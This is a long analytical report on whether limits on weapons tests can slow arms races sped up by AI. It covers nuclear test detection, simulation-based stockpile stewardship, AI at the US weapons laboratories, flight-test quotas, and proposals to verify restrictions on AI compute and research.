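The public seismic record is consistent with an explosion but does not prove that one occurred, or that it was nuclear. The United States may have unreleased intelligence. How much China would have learned from a secret test depends on the test's true yield. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could validate some more advanced designs. The second range includes yields just below the network's detection threshold, so better detection at those yields would be especially useful.

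### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives together with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to try to improve the detection of forbidden nuclear tests. The agency was especially interested in muffled explosions, the kind it says China conducted in 2020. It recorded the result with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and samplers for chemicals and the tracers. Scientists will use the data to check their models and refine the software used to look for small tests.

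An explosion of known size lets analysts check their estimates against the true figure, as the Soviet data of 1988 did. Using several kinds of sensor may also help where seismic waves alone are ambiguous. But analysts misjudged Soviet yields in the past because they applied Nevada measurements to different rock, so they will need to be careful when they use the new results to judge events at Lop Nur.

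### When inspection reveals too much

Inspectors at a test site could learn things that distant sensors cannot detect, but governments have reasons to keep them out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the access a country needs to be sure its rival is complying may also reveal secrets that would help it copy or defeat the rival's weapons. If no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they may fail to agree even though both would prefer a limit.

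If the two countries with armed hovercraft banned a certain kind of engine, an inspector who opened a hovercraft to check the engine might also learn where its armour was thinnest. A limit of four missile firings a year would be easier to check, because each country could count the other's launches from its own shore.

CORRTEX put foreign inspectors unusually close to a weapon. To interpret the readings, they needed to know where the bomb sat inside its canister and what materials surrounded it. In *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky judged the treaty's final inspection rules adequate, but warned that they would restrict how a country ran its tests and add a significant fraction to the cost of testing.

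The secret a government wants to keep from inspectors is sometimes itself a violation. In a comment at Arms Control Wonk, David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the period, recalls that some Soviet officials feared inspections under a chemical weapons treaty because inspectors might discover the country's illegal biological weapons. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore ambiguous, since a government with no violation to hide may also refuse.

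Test limits can avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy when a signal that crosses the border carries enough information to check the rule and little else. A seismometer in Norway can measure a Soviet explosion without revealing how the bomb works. Missile flight tests avoid the trade-off less well, because telemetry reveals more about a missile than its size.

Distant monitoring also works best when the limit is well within what sensors can measure. The 150-kiloton limit required precise estimates of explosive yield, so the two governments measured it with a cable ten metres from the bomb. A complete ban does not require precise estimates for large explosions, but it also covers explosions too small to identify from a distance, and inspectors cannot investigate those until the 1996 treaty is in force.

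### Tests ranked by visibility

The ranking below runs from the most visible test to the least, judged by what other countries can detect without entering the site.

| Rank | Type of test | What outsiders can detect | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear explosion above about 500 tonnes | Seismic waves around the world, sometimes radioactive gas | The bomb's design |
| 2 | Missile strike that destroys a satellite | The launch, the loss of the satellite and the debris | The quality of the homing sensor |
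| 3 | Long-range missile flight | The heat of the launch, the path on radar and radio signals | Accuracy, and any encrypted data |
| 4 | Laboratory experiment | At most, building work and traffic at a known site | The experiment and its results |
| 5 | Software trial | Almost nothing | The program, its purpose and its results |

Explosions rank first partly because many countries can check the evidence. A scientist in Norway can examine a signal that an American official calls a nuclear test. Many countries can also check for debris from a destroyed satellite. Missile flights rank lower because the best evidence comes from the military satellites and radars of a few countries, which are reluctant to disclose it, as in the dispute over the SS-25.

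This ranking by ease of detection assumes large, complete tests. Even at a site that seismologists watch closely, a nuclear explosion of a few tons is harder to detect than a missile flight, though easier to detect than a laboratory experiment. An anti-satellite missile that deliberately misses its target leaves no debris and can pass for a missile-defence trial. Short-range missiles are also harder to observe than long-range ones.

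Laboratory experiments are easier to detect than software trials because they sometimes need tunnels, deliveries and new buildings, which satellites can photograph. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* lists a 2023 analysis of such images that found worrying levels of activity at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites. The images cannot show whether the underground work is legal.

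A weapons test simulated in software may leave no outward sign. A satellite can photograph the building that houses a supercomputer, but the image can't show whether the machine is modelling a warhead or the weather. To find out, inspectors would have to read the code and its results, which are the secrets a weapons laboratory most wants to protect.

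## Whether computer simulation can replace nuclear tests

If designers could learn everything from a simulation that they learn from an explosion, a government could develop new warheads without breaking the test ban, and other countries would have little chance of noticing. The best public evidence on whether this is possible comes from the United States, which held its last nuclear test in 1992. Since then it has maintained its warheads through stockpile stewardship, a programme that combines simulation, laboratory experiments and the records of past tests.

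### How stockpile stewardship works

Technicians take apart some warheads each year. When they find a change, such as a cracked part, scientists calculate whether it would stop the weapon from working.

The calculations depend on experiments that stay within the moratorium. In hydrodynamic tests, scientists use conventional explosives to study how parts of a weapon move, without any nuclear yield. At Livermore, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the world's most energetic laser, briefly recreates some of the conditions in a nuclear explosion so scientists can measure how materials behave. An accelerator at Los Alamos supplies data on nuclear reactions. Some of its systems are 50 years old, and in September 2026 NNSA moved a project to modernise them into the design phase (NNSA 2026). This investment suggests that the agency still considers experiments necessary.

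Scientists check the software against archived test data by simulating an old explosion and comparing the result with what instruments recorded at the time. If the two disagree, something in the software is probably wrong. Agreement gives scientists more reason to trust the software when they change one part to match what the technicians found. But a program with enough adjustable settings can match an old result for the wrong reasons.

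The Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories review each other's work. Mark Herrmann, who directs weapons physics and design at Livermore, says in an article published by Los Alamos that this review matters even more now that neither lab can conduct nuclear tests.

### What El Capitan is for

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Livermore, began classified work in 2025 and can do about 1.7 quintillion calculations a second on a standard benchmark. According to NNSA's *ASC Quarterly Highlights* (2025), Livermore's designers soon used it for three-dimensional simulations in the annual assessment of American warheads.

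If an object is the same all the way round, like a barrel, engineers can simulate one slice and assume that the rest behaves the same way. A warhead that has aged unevenly, like a barrel with a crack on one side, needs a full three-dimensional simulation, which takes much more computing. The software divides the object into small cells and calculates what happens in each one over many short time steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows about sixteenfold.

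El Capitan is about 20 times as fast as the machine it replaced, according to SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*. That is enough to halve the width of a simulation's cells and still finish slightly sooner, or to run 20 simulations at the old resolution in the time one used to take.

*Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and Computing Team*, the Service to America Medals citation for the team behind the machine, states that until recently most computers were too rudimentary to model everything needed for a full assessment. The citation may exaggerate the new machine's advantages, since it was written to praise the team. But if it is right, officials certified American warheads for more than two decades with the help of incomplete simulations, and must have relied heavily on old test data and the judgement of people who remembered the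 tests.

### Surrogate models

A detailed simulation can be too slow to run thousands of times, even on a fast computer. Engineers can train a machine-learning model, called a surrogate model, on the results of a slow simulation to predict further results quickly.

A truck crash is a harmless example of using a physical test to build a simulation. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how engineers at Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, used rockets to drive a prototype truck into a barrier. They plan to use the data to build a simulation tool for many other kinds of crash.

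Suppose a detailed simulation of a truck crash takes ten hours to run (the numbers here are invented). Engineers simulate crashes at 20, 40 and 60 kilometres an hour and train a surrogate model on how far the front of the truck crumples. The surrogate learns that this distance grows with the square of the speed, and can then predict it for any speed in a fraction of a second.

| Speed | Used in training? | Detailed simulation | Surrogate |
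|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | Yes | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| 40 km/h | Yes | 32 cm | 32 cm |
| 50 km/h | No | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| 60 km/h | Yes | 72 cm | 72 cm |
| 90 km/h | No | 88 cm | 162 cm |

The surrogate is right at 50 kilometres an hour, which is within the range of speeds it was trained on, but badly wrong at 90. The soft front of this truck is only 80 centimetres long. Above about 63 kilometres an hour, it is completely crushed and the truck hits the barrier with a chassis ten times as stiff. None of the training crashes was fast enough to reach the chassis, so the surrogate's training data contained no information about its effect. The surrogate's output also doesn't indicate that the force on the cargo would be ten times as great.

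More training runs at higher speeds would fix this, provided that the detailed simulation models the chassis correctly. If it doesn't, the surrogate will reproduce the error. The engineers would discover the error only by crashing a real truck at that speed, and a test ban rules out the equivalent test of a nuclear weapon.

### What AI does at the weapons laboratories

*AI*, a Department of Energy web page on its national security work, says surrogate models are "dramatically speeding up" simulations of the stockpile and that AI might drastically cut the time needed to field a new weapon. NNSA's newsletter gives more specific figures, which the table combines with the figure for El Capitan.

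| Task | Reported gain | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model of the W93 submarine warhead and its reentry body | From six months to six weeks | AI tools and new modelling methods |
| Running that model | 35 times faster | The same tools, on new graphics processors |
| Removing small details from a model so that it runs smoothly | From hours or days to under a second | An AI agent that follows plain-English instructions |
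| Estimating the uncertainty in a result | Up to 100 times faster | New statistical methods |
| Simulating designs in three dimensions at Livermore | About 20 times faster | El Capitan |

Some of these gains have little to do with AI, and others concern preparation more than prediction. The W93 work produced a model of structural dynamics, or how a structure responds to forces such as vibration and shock. Engineers can check such a model in a laboratory or on a test flight, without a nuclear explosion.

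The laboratories also use commercial language models. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three weapons laboratories share. The laboratory said Venado's uses included studying ageing plutonium, and NNSA's then acting head said the agency was using AI to analyse data, plan experiments and run facilities. A language model can help scientists write software or choose which simulation to run next, but they still need to check its suggestions against physics.

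Brandon Williams, who now runs NNSA, says in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the government's AI platform for science will help to improve warhead designs, and that the laboratories have already used a commercial model to design a test vehicle. He also says that AI can support human experts but never replace their judgement or accountability. In *Remarks at SW21* (2026), he put NNSA's spending on AI that year at $600 million, equal to about 2.5 percent of its budget for weapons work.

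### The twentyfold speed-up

In February 2026 the Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes the production of new warheads, reported in a press release, *U.S. nuclear warhead agency to "go fast"* (2026), that Livermore and Los Alamos had both made warhead design computation 20 times faster. The release listed the gain under AI. In earlier, more precise notes from the same conference, in *Bulletin 373* (2026), the group credited Livermore's gain to the El Capitan supercomputer and said that Los Alamos expected a comparable gain from combining AI with the Venado supercomputer.

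Brad Wallin, Livermore's deputy director for strategic deterrence, confirmed his laboratory's figure to SIGNAL Media, saying that El Capitan was "about a factor of 20 faster" than its predecessor. He added that AI was not the reason for buying the machine and that Livermore was only beginning to explore AI on it. The speed-up at Livermore therefore comes from hardware. The evidence for Los Alamos is weaker because it comes from an opponent's notes on a talk and does not separate the effects of AI and the computer.

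Faster computing also shortens only the part of weapon development spent waiting for calculations. Suppose a warhead takes ten years to develop and engineers spend two of those years waiting for calculations. Computing 20 times faster cuts that wait to about five weeks, but the project still takes 8.1 years.

Better simulation would remove only part of the delay, because much of the remaining time is spent on manufacturing. Wallin said that projects now take far longer than in the Cold War, when all the factories were running, and that the government had since invested heavily in science but much less in production. Scheber (2025), in *Responsive Infrastructure*, dates the breakdown of production to 1989, three years before testing stopped.

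### Whether simulation can predict a new design

Some people argue that AI simulation will erode the test ban. For this to happen, simulation must predict how an untested design will behave, and designers and commanders must trust the prediction. For the ban to lose its effect on every nuclear power, each one must also have enough data to make such predictions.

The best support for the erosion argument's claim about prediction is Livermore's W87-1, a warhead for the next American land-based missile. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) calls it the first modern warhead that will be entirely newly manufactured, with new materials and production methods. The laboratory expects to finish the first one in fiscal year 2033. It also expects to certify the warhead without a nuclear test, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) credited partly to the El Capitan supercomputer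 and experiments at the National Ignition Facility.

The W87-1 warhead is based on nuclear components that the United States has already tested, so its design is close to ones for which test data exist. If it is certified without a nuclear test, that will show that simulation can account for new materials and manufacturing in a familiar design, but it will provide little evidence about whether simulation would work for a radically different one.

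Experience at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a reason for caution about relying more heavily on simulation. Livermore had hoped to reach ignition there by 2012, and its simulations had suggested that this was possible. Ignition, in which fusion reactions release more energy than the laser delivers to the target, took until 2022. Scientists could keep firing the laser and correcting their models, but the test ban rules out that kind of trial and error with a complete warhead.

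Computers have improved greatly since 2012, so the next prediction might be better. More computing power reduces the errors from using large cells, and AI can search far more designs than a human team. But neither automatically corrects physics that the programmers got wrong or left out. *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), an article in Livermore's magazine *Science & Technology Review*, warns that even ageing parts of existing weapons may not behave exactly as expected.

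Simulation can still speed up innovation without predicting radical designs, because a government can put tested nuclear parts into a weapon with a new purpose. In *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, Liang (2026) finds hints in NNSA's budget request of three novel weapons, one of them probably a modern bomb for destroying bunkers. Whether simulation is enough for these weapons will depend largely on how much their nuclear parts differ from tested ones, which the request does not reveal.

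### Whether designers and generals will trust it

Officials already trust simulation for existing warheads, as the annual certifications show. They have also begun to accept fewer tests of other kinds. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, NNSA got the B61-13 bomb into production quickly in part by skipping flight tests it would once have required, because the bomb was so similar to the B61-12. Williams said managers had given clear instructions to accept more risk to the programme, and that the first bomb was finished almost a year early.

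This is evidence of trust in a close variant of a known weapon, and a lack of flight tests is much less serious than a lack of nuclear tests. A commander might accept a familiar bomb with fewer flight tests but refuse a new warhead that nobody has ever exploded.

Today's designers may also trust simulations more than their predecessors did for the poor reason that few of them have seen a test prove their predictions wrong. Someone who was 30 at the last American test is now about 64, and *Scaling El Capitan* (Hill, 2025) lists a workforce new to nuclear weapons among the challenges facing Livermore.

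Surrogate models let scientists run thousands of variations and see how much the results differ. If nearly all the variations work, designers can be more confident, but only about the uncertainties they chose to vary. In the truck example, engineers could try a thousand speeds below 60 kilometres an hour without learning anything about the chassis.

Peer review can catch some mistakes, but it works best when the two laboratories make different ones. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of missing a fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 percent. If both rely on the same AI model and repeat its errors, the chance could be close to 10 percent. Shared AI tools could therefore make agreement between the laboratories look more reassuring than it should.

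A government that wants a weapon only as a deterrent may not need much confidence in an untested warhead, because a rival that thinks it will probably work has good reason not to attack. Designers would need more confidence in a weapon meant to destroy a particular bunker, because it would serve its purpose only if it worked.

### Whether rivals have the data

Williams says that stewardship has provided insights into how weapons perform and age "that no other country can match". American officials have reason to praise their own programme, but if the claim is true, simulation may free the United States from the test ban's limits well before it frees most of its rivals.

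Russia is the most likely exception. Its scientists can check their software against a large archive of Soviet test data. How well they can use it depends on the quality of the old records and on computers, experiments and experienced staff, about which Russia publishes little. China has far fewer tests to draw on but may have better access to computers and AI experts. A fast computer would help China explore designs close to those it has tested, but would not help it determine where its models stop being reliable.

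Alves Lozano (2025), in *From Ground Zero to Zeroes and Ones*, argues that governments should keep investing in simulations built on past tests because simulations preserve secrecy and avoid the dangers of explosions. She concedes that no digital data is better than data from real tests. Her argument is a good reason for the United States not to resume testing, but it is less persuasive for a country with almost no data from past tests.

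### Countries with many past tests

For the United States, and probably Russia, better simulation could both weaken the test ban's effect on innovation and make the ban easier to keep. Suppose a government wants ten new warhead designs but, with old computers, would trust only two without a test. The ban blocks the other eight. If better simulation raises the number it trusts to seven, the ban blocks only three, so the government has less reason to break it.

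American officials have presented simulation both as a way to maintain existing weapons and as a way to develop new ones. When Livermore unveiled its El Capitan supercomputer in 2024, Corey Hinderstein, then a senior NNSA official, said that it would help keep the stockpile safe and reliable "without the need to resume underground nuclear testing" (Nextgov, *Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer is officially fastest in the world*, 2024). By May 2026 Williams was saying that the era of "primarily emphasizing Stockpile Stewardship is over". He wanted to field new weapons in five years instead of ten or more, and to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028.

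If NNSA meets these goals without a nuclear test, the ban will have done little to slow this group of weapons. Simulation would be only part of the reason, since NNSA is also spending more on factories and choosing designs that are easier to produce. The ban's effect began to weaken before AI, as the laboratories have been replacing tests with calculations since the 1990s. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers."

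AI could also increase the pressure to test. If it proposes many promising designs unlike any that have been tested, scientists will have more ideas that only an explosion could confirm. A government that was content with old designs might then start to see the ban as a serious constraint. So far, publicly known American warhead plans, such as the W87-1 and the W93, stay close to tested designs.

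### Countries with few past tests

India, Pakistan and North Korea have held at most six tests each. A model with six adjustable settings can often match six results perfectly and still be badly wrong about the seventh. The United States can adjust its software to match some of its many tests and check its predictions against the rest, but a country with six tests has almost none left for such a check. The complete ban therefore still keeps these countries from developing advanced warheads they can trust, even if they buy excellent computers.

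Some countries have more reason to test than the United States does. Good software makes each new test more useful, because scientists can use the result to correct many simulations at once. If software cuts the tests a new design needs from 20 to 5, a country still can't complete the design without breaking the test ban. But it could hold the five tests in quick succession and stop, leaving other governments much less time to respond than a long series would.

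Simulation makes less difference for a country that has never tested, because a simple bomb probably doesn't need a test and simulation can't supply the nuclear material.

A country that has conducted few nuclear tests could gain more from an ally's test records than from a faster computer. Britain, for example, could draw on American experience from the two countries' joint tests. If another nuclear power shared its test data with an ally, the ally could check its simulations against explosions it had not carried out itself, and seismic monitoring would not detect the transfer.

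## Whether test limits could slow a weapons race sped up by AI

AI could make physical trials the slowest step in developing some weapons. If engineers can design a missile in weeks instead of years, but commanders won't rely on it until it has been flown, a limit on test flights also limits how fast new missiles appear. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly proposed a test limit to slow a weapons race sped up by AI. The argument for one draws on arithmetic, a few early projects and the record of older treaties.

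Suppose a missile takes eight years to develop, five for design and three for test flights. A treaty that doubles the time for test flights lengthens the project from 8 years to 11, an increase of 38 percent. If AI has already cut the design work to six months, the same treaty lengthens the project from 3.5 years to 6.5, an increase of 86 percent.

This argument fails if another step takes longer than the trials. American warhead projects, for example, are held up largely by the time it takes to build factories, which better design software does not shorten.

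### A missile, a drone and a program

The table applies the test-quota model to three kinds of weapon. All the numbers are invented.

| | Hypersonic glider | Cheap attack drone | Cyber or targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed | 15 flights | 500 flights | 1,000,000 runs |
| Fastest pace with AI | 1 a month | 50 a day | 100,000 a day |
| Time without a quota | 15 months | 10 days | 10 days |
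| National quota | 3 a year | 1,000 a year | 1,000,000 a year |
| Time under the quota | 5 years | 6 months | 1 year |
| Could rivals count the trials? | Nearly all | Very few | None |

Suppose that before AI, the glider's engineers needed four months between flights. Their 15 flights would have taken five years with or without the quota. With AI they could finish in 15 months, but the quota would still make them take five years.

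The quota does less if AI also reduces the number of flights the glider needs. If five are enough, it imposes only 20 months.

Tests of the drone and the software would be hard to detect, although the quota would slow both even more if countries obeyed it. A team could fly 500 drone trials over a farm in ten days, and satellite images could not distinguish them from crop spraying. Engineers can test targeting software indoors on recorded video, or a cyber weapon on a copy of the target's network.

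A flight quota that works only for gliders would give governments a reason to move their AI effort to drones and software. They could also keep improving the missiles they already have, because a new guidance program may need few extra flights. SALT II also did not limit improvements in accuracy. A flight quota could therefore slow the development of new long-range missiles, many of which carry nuclear weapons, but not the AI arms race as a whole.

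### Aires Tide

The most detailed public example of AI shortening the time from design to flight is Aires Tide, an American test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on its way to a target. NNSA (2026) announced it in June as the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and AI tools. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that engineers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026. The same work normally takes about two years.

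NNSA says the project was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. Sandia's dates suggest it was closer to five times faster, which is still a large gain, but those dates don't include the drop tests in May.

SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* describes how the engineers connected AI to their existing simulation software. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in place without overheating, and the AI would run the simulations, compare the results and present several options. A 3D printer then made the 11-foot body from a nickel alloy in less than six days. Much of the savings in time and money came from the printing rather than the AI.

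The team still had to test the vehicle physically, first in wind tunnels and then by dropping two smaller versions from a balloon about 32,000 feet above Utah. It recovered one of them. NNSA called both flights successful. At 95 percent confidence, two successes in two flights show only that a vehicle works at least 22 percent of the time.

The drops were also much gentler than a real re-entry. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height reaches only about 440 metres a second, while a warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters at roughly 7,000. The flights could check the vehicle's stability and sensors but not how it would survive the conditions it is meant to measure. Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator not intended for production, so no commander had to decide whether to trust it.

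Another Sandia project, the Atrax test, shows why engineers still want flights at full speed. A rocket carried an instrumented re-entry vehicle to gather data for the W93 submarine warhead. Sandia Lab News' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* explains that air flow and vibration interact during re-entry in ways that are hard to reproduce on the ground. Engineers can now replace estimates in their models with measurements.

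Atrax also shows how a government might get around a quota. The test vehicle did not have to look like the planned weapon, which helped the team fly it within about 18 months of receiving funding. It flew about two years before the W93's first scheduled flight test. A treaty that counted only flights of complete weapons would not have covered this one, so a useful quota would have to include flights of research rockets that carry re-entry vehicles.

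American laboratories are using some of their added speed to run more flight tests. Sandia National Laboratories says that AI and 3D printing will let engineers test in flight more often, and the Aires Tide team is considering printing vehicles at the test range. A printer that takes six days to make a vehicle body could produce about 60 a year, ten times as many as could fly under a quota of six flights a year. Sandia's *Developing new and improved safety technology for nuclear weapons* describes SkyFox, a low-cost vehicle meant to speed up experiments with hypersonic gliders. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Hypersonic Nuclear Weapon Is Already On its Way* links hypersonic test beds to two programmes for future re-entry vehicles, which would together cost about $280 million in fiscal 2027.

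This spending suggests that the laboratories expect to keep needing flight tests. NNSA's *Joint Test Assembly Flight Tests* (2018) said that virtual tests could not duplicate the conditions of a real flight. That statement predates the new AI tools and comes from an agency defending its tests, but the Atrax engineers gave much the same reason years later.

### Trials that nobody can see

A treaty cannot limit tests that its parties cannot count. Lamberth and Scharre pointed out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one of the same kind. Inspectors could examine its software, but the owner could install a different version after they left, which takes far less time than building another missile.

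Inspectors have better tools for checking nuclear weapons than for checking AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks produce their results, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts, let alone a rival government.

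Lamberth and Scharre suggest restricting things that outsiders can observe. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones, whether or not AI controls them. They could also set rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels. A test limit could likewise count launches and ignore the software on board. This avoids the need to inspect software on long-range missiles but leaves most software unrestricted.

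### War and civilian work as substitutes for trials

A country at war can test weapons on its enemy. Russia and Ukraine have both repeatedly changed their drones in response to what happened in battle. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and President Putin described the launch as a test in combat conditions.

Negotiators could count combat launches towards a quota, but a government fighting a war would probably not stop firing when it reached the limit. If the treaty exempted combat, countries at war could keep learning from launches after countries at peace had used up their quotas. Allies of a country at war could also send it new weapons and collect the results.

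This objection is much weaker for nuclear missiles, because countries don't fire intercontinental missiles at enemies to collect test data, such as how well a heat shield performs. Combat is most useful for improving drones, short-range missiles and targeting software, which would be hard to limit with a quota anyway.

Civilian work provides similar cover. A company testing delivery drones learns about navigation and obstacle avoidance, and much of that knowledge would also be useful for attack drones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe into why some technologies are harder to restrict than others. Missiles in silos are fairly easy to distinguish from civilian equipment, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors may learn commercial secrets by examining it. Small drones and AI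 software are more like fermenters than missiles.

### Untested autonomous weapons

Limiting tests could make some weapons more dangerous to civilians. If a weapon selects its own targets, trials help show how often it selects the wrong ones. A government under pressure may put the weapon into service even if a treaty has limited those trials, and it would then know less about how often the weapon makes mistakes.

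To be 95 percent confident that a drone mistakes a civilian for a soldier less than once in 1,000 trials, commanders would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If a treaty allowed at most 300 trials, they could show only that the rate is below about one in 100. Simulated trials could help, but they would be least reliable for situations the programmers had not thought of.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, describes an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in which Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. It cites a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was old data in Maven, an AI-driven intelligence system, which still classed the school as a military site. By this account the missile hit the place it was aimed at, so more test flights would not have revealed the error.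 A trial that compared Maven's target list with recent information might have revealed it.

Exempting safety trials from the quota would create a loophole, because a trial that shows why a drone confuses a farmer with a soldier also helps engineers make it better at finding soldiers. A more promising approach would combine a maximum with a minimum. For example, a treaty could allow 1,000 trials a year and forbid any country to deploy an autonomous drone that has had fewer than 3,000 trials. The drone would take at least three years to reach service, and it would be well tested. But rivals would find both numbers hard to check, and a government that was losing a war would be tempted to ignore the minimum.

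The danger is smaller for long-range nuclear missiles, because a person chooses the target. Unreliable missiles may even make a government less willing to strike first. This is another reason to limit tests of missiles before tests of autonomous weapons.

### What specialists in AI arms control propose

Specialists include limits on testing in their definitions of arms control, but few of their proposals for AI would cap the number of tests, and many would require more testing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a proposal by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison to make companies stress-test new AI models before release. In AI policy, a "test" usually means a check for dangerous behaviour, whereas a missile test is a step towards a usable weapon. A single test of an autonomous weapon can serve both purposes, so a simple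 cap would work poorly because it would also limit safety checks.

Lamberth and Scharre thought that a complete ban on military AI was unworkable, but that governments might ban particular uses if the bans were clear and others could check compliance. They compared the situation to the decades around 1900, when governments tried to restrict aircraft, submarines and gas without knowing how these weapons would develop. The leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss arms limits, with modest results.

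Lamberth and Scharre saw some reason in the same history to act early, because armed forces may give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) go further in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. They think AI is a poor fit for treaties that limit things inspectors can count, because its main effects may come through changes to other systems. They want governments, AI companies and weapons experts to agree on restraint before military planners adopt the technology. A conference they helped organise in California in April 2026 produced seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but none limits weapon tests.

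Shaw and colleagues list testing among the practical obstacles to building nuclear weapons, along with nuclear material and precise manufacturing. They also warn that AI could help technically advanced countries overcome some of these obstacles. If they are right, keeping the remaining physical obstacles in place becomes more valuable as the design work gets easier. This is the argument for test limits, though Shaw and colleagues do not make it.

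Others oppose any such agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) observes that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. But governments have sometimes accepted limits on valuable weapons when their rivals did too, as with battleships in 1922.

### Restricting the AI instead

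Governments could instead try to slow the development of AI that speeds up weapon design. Most such proposals are meant to prevent dangerous AI systems, but they might also slow the weapons race as a side effect.

Computing power is the most visible target, because companies train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each have to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Both could continue to develop AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing.

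Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check rules on large-scale computing:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

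They conclude that governments could eventually be confident in such checks, with several methods backing one another up. The last three methods could start fairly soon, but the technical ones need much more research, and engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of the devices. Missile-tracking satellites and radars, by contrast, have existed for decades.

Monitoring also raises a new secrecy problem. To check the size of a training run, inspectors may want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what they are running. A rival could use this information to judge how quickly the country could expand its military computing. Daley expects governments to respond by withholding data, which would increase doubt about compliance and lead to demands for more access. He compares this to the 1963 dispute over how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear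 tests would need. He thinks each side's number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt was acceptable, which seismologists could not have settled.

Limits on training would do little about AI that weapons laboratories already have. The Aires Tide engineers used a model from OpenAI and the laboratories' own supercomputers, and a ban on training larger models would have left them with both. Running a trained model generally takes far less computing power than training it, and copying one is easy. A government would therefore have to restrict AI before it became useful to weapon designers, which is no longer possible for some weapons.

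Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Lamberth and Scharre report that the amount needed for one standard image-recognition task halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a training run that needed 8,000 chips would need about 500 three years later. Governments would have to keep tightening a limit on computing power or also restrict research into better methods.

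Research is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the advances behind two well-known AI models. Researchers developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight top-end chips provide, which is too little for any known method to detect reliably. Some ideas work only at a large scale, and proving them would take more chips and be easier to notice.

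Scher lists 28 possible measures, including whistleblower rewards, search warrants, code reviews and sting operations. Probably only tens of thousands of people can make major advances, so inspectors could focus on them. But AI systems are taking over more of this research, and a government can copy and hide a program much more easily than it can hide a team of scientists. Scher estimates that a legal ban would cut research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, but calls that figure speculative.

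A pause in AI development may also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep building data centres, so a country that secretly restarts its research after two years has far more computing power than at the start. In Gan's example, the country that is behind could at first catch up with the leader in 12 months of secret work, but after two years it would need less than six. The other country then has less time to respond, so both must spend more on monitoring, and cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means the countries would never agree to pause. These results depend on assumed numbers and are not forecasts.

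A ban on missile flights would have a similar problem. Engineers could keep improving their designs and simulations during the ban. If a new glider needed 15 test flights when the ban began but five by the time a country abandoned it, that country could finish testing in five months instead of 15 by flying once a month. It might also have several designs waiting, as the Soviet Union had bombs ready to test in 1961. A quota would reduce the pressure to abandon the limits by letting governments test some of their new designs each year.

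Another advantage of capping missile flights, for anyone who only wants to slow weapons, is that it does not affect hospitals or software companies. A cap on computing power could affect both. The main advantage of restricting AI is that it could also slow the design of drones and cyber weapons, which a test quota would miss. But for missiles, counting launches is much simpler than inspecting data centres, and governments already know how to do it.

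### The talks of 2026

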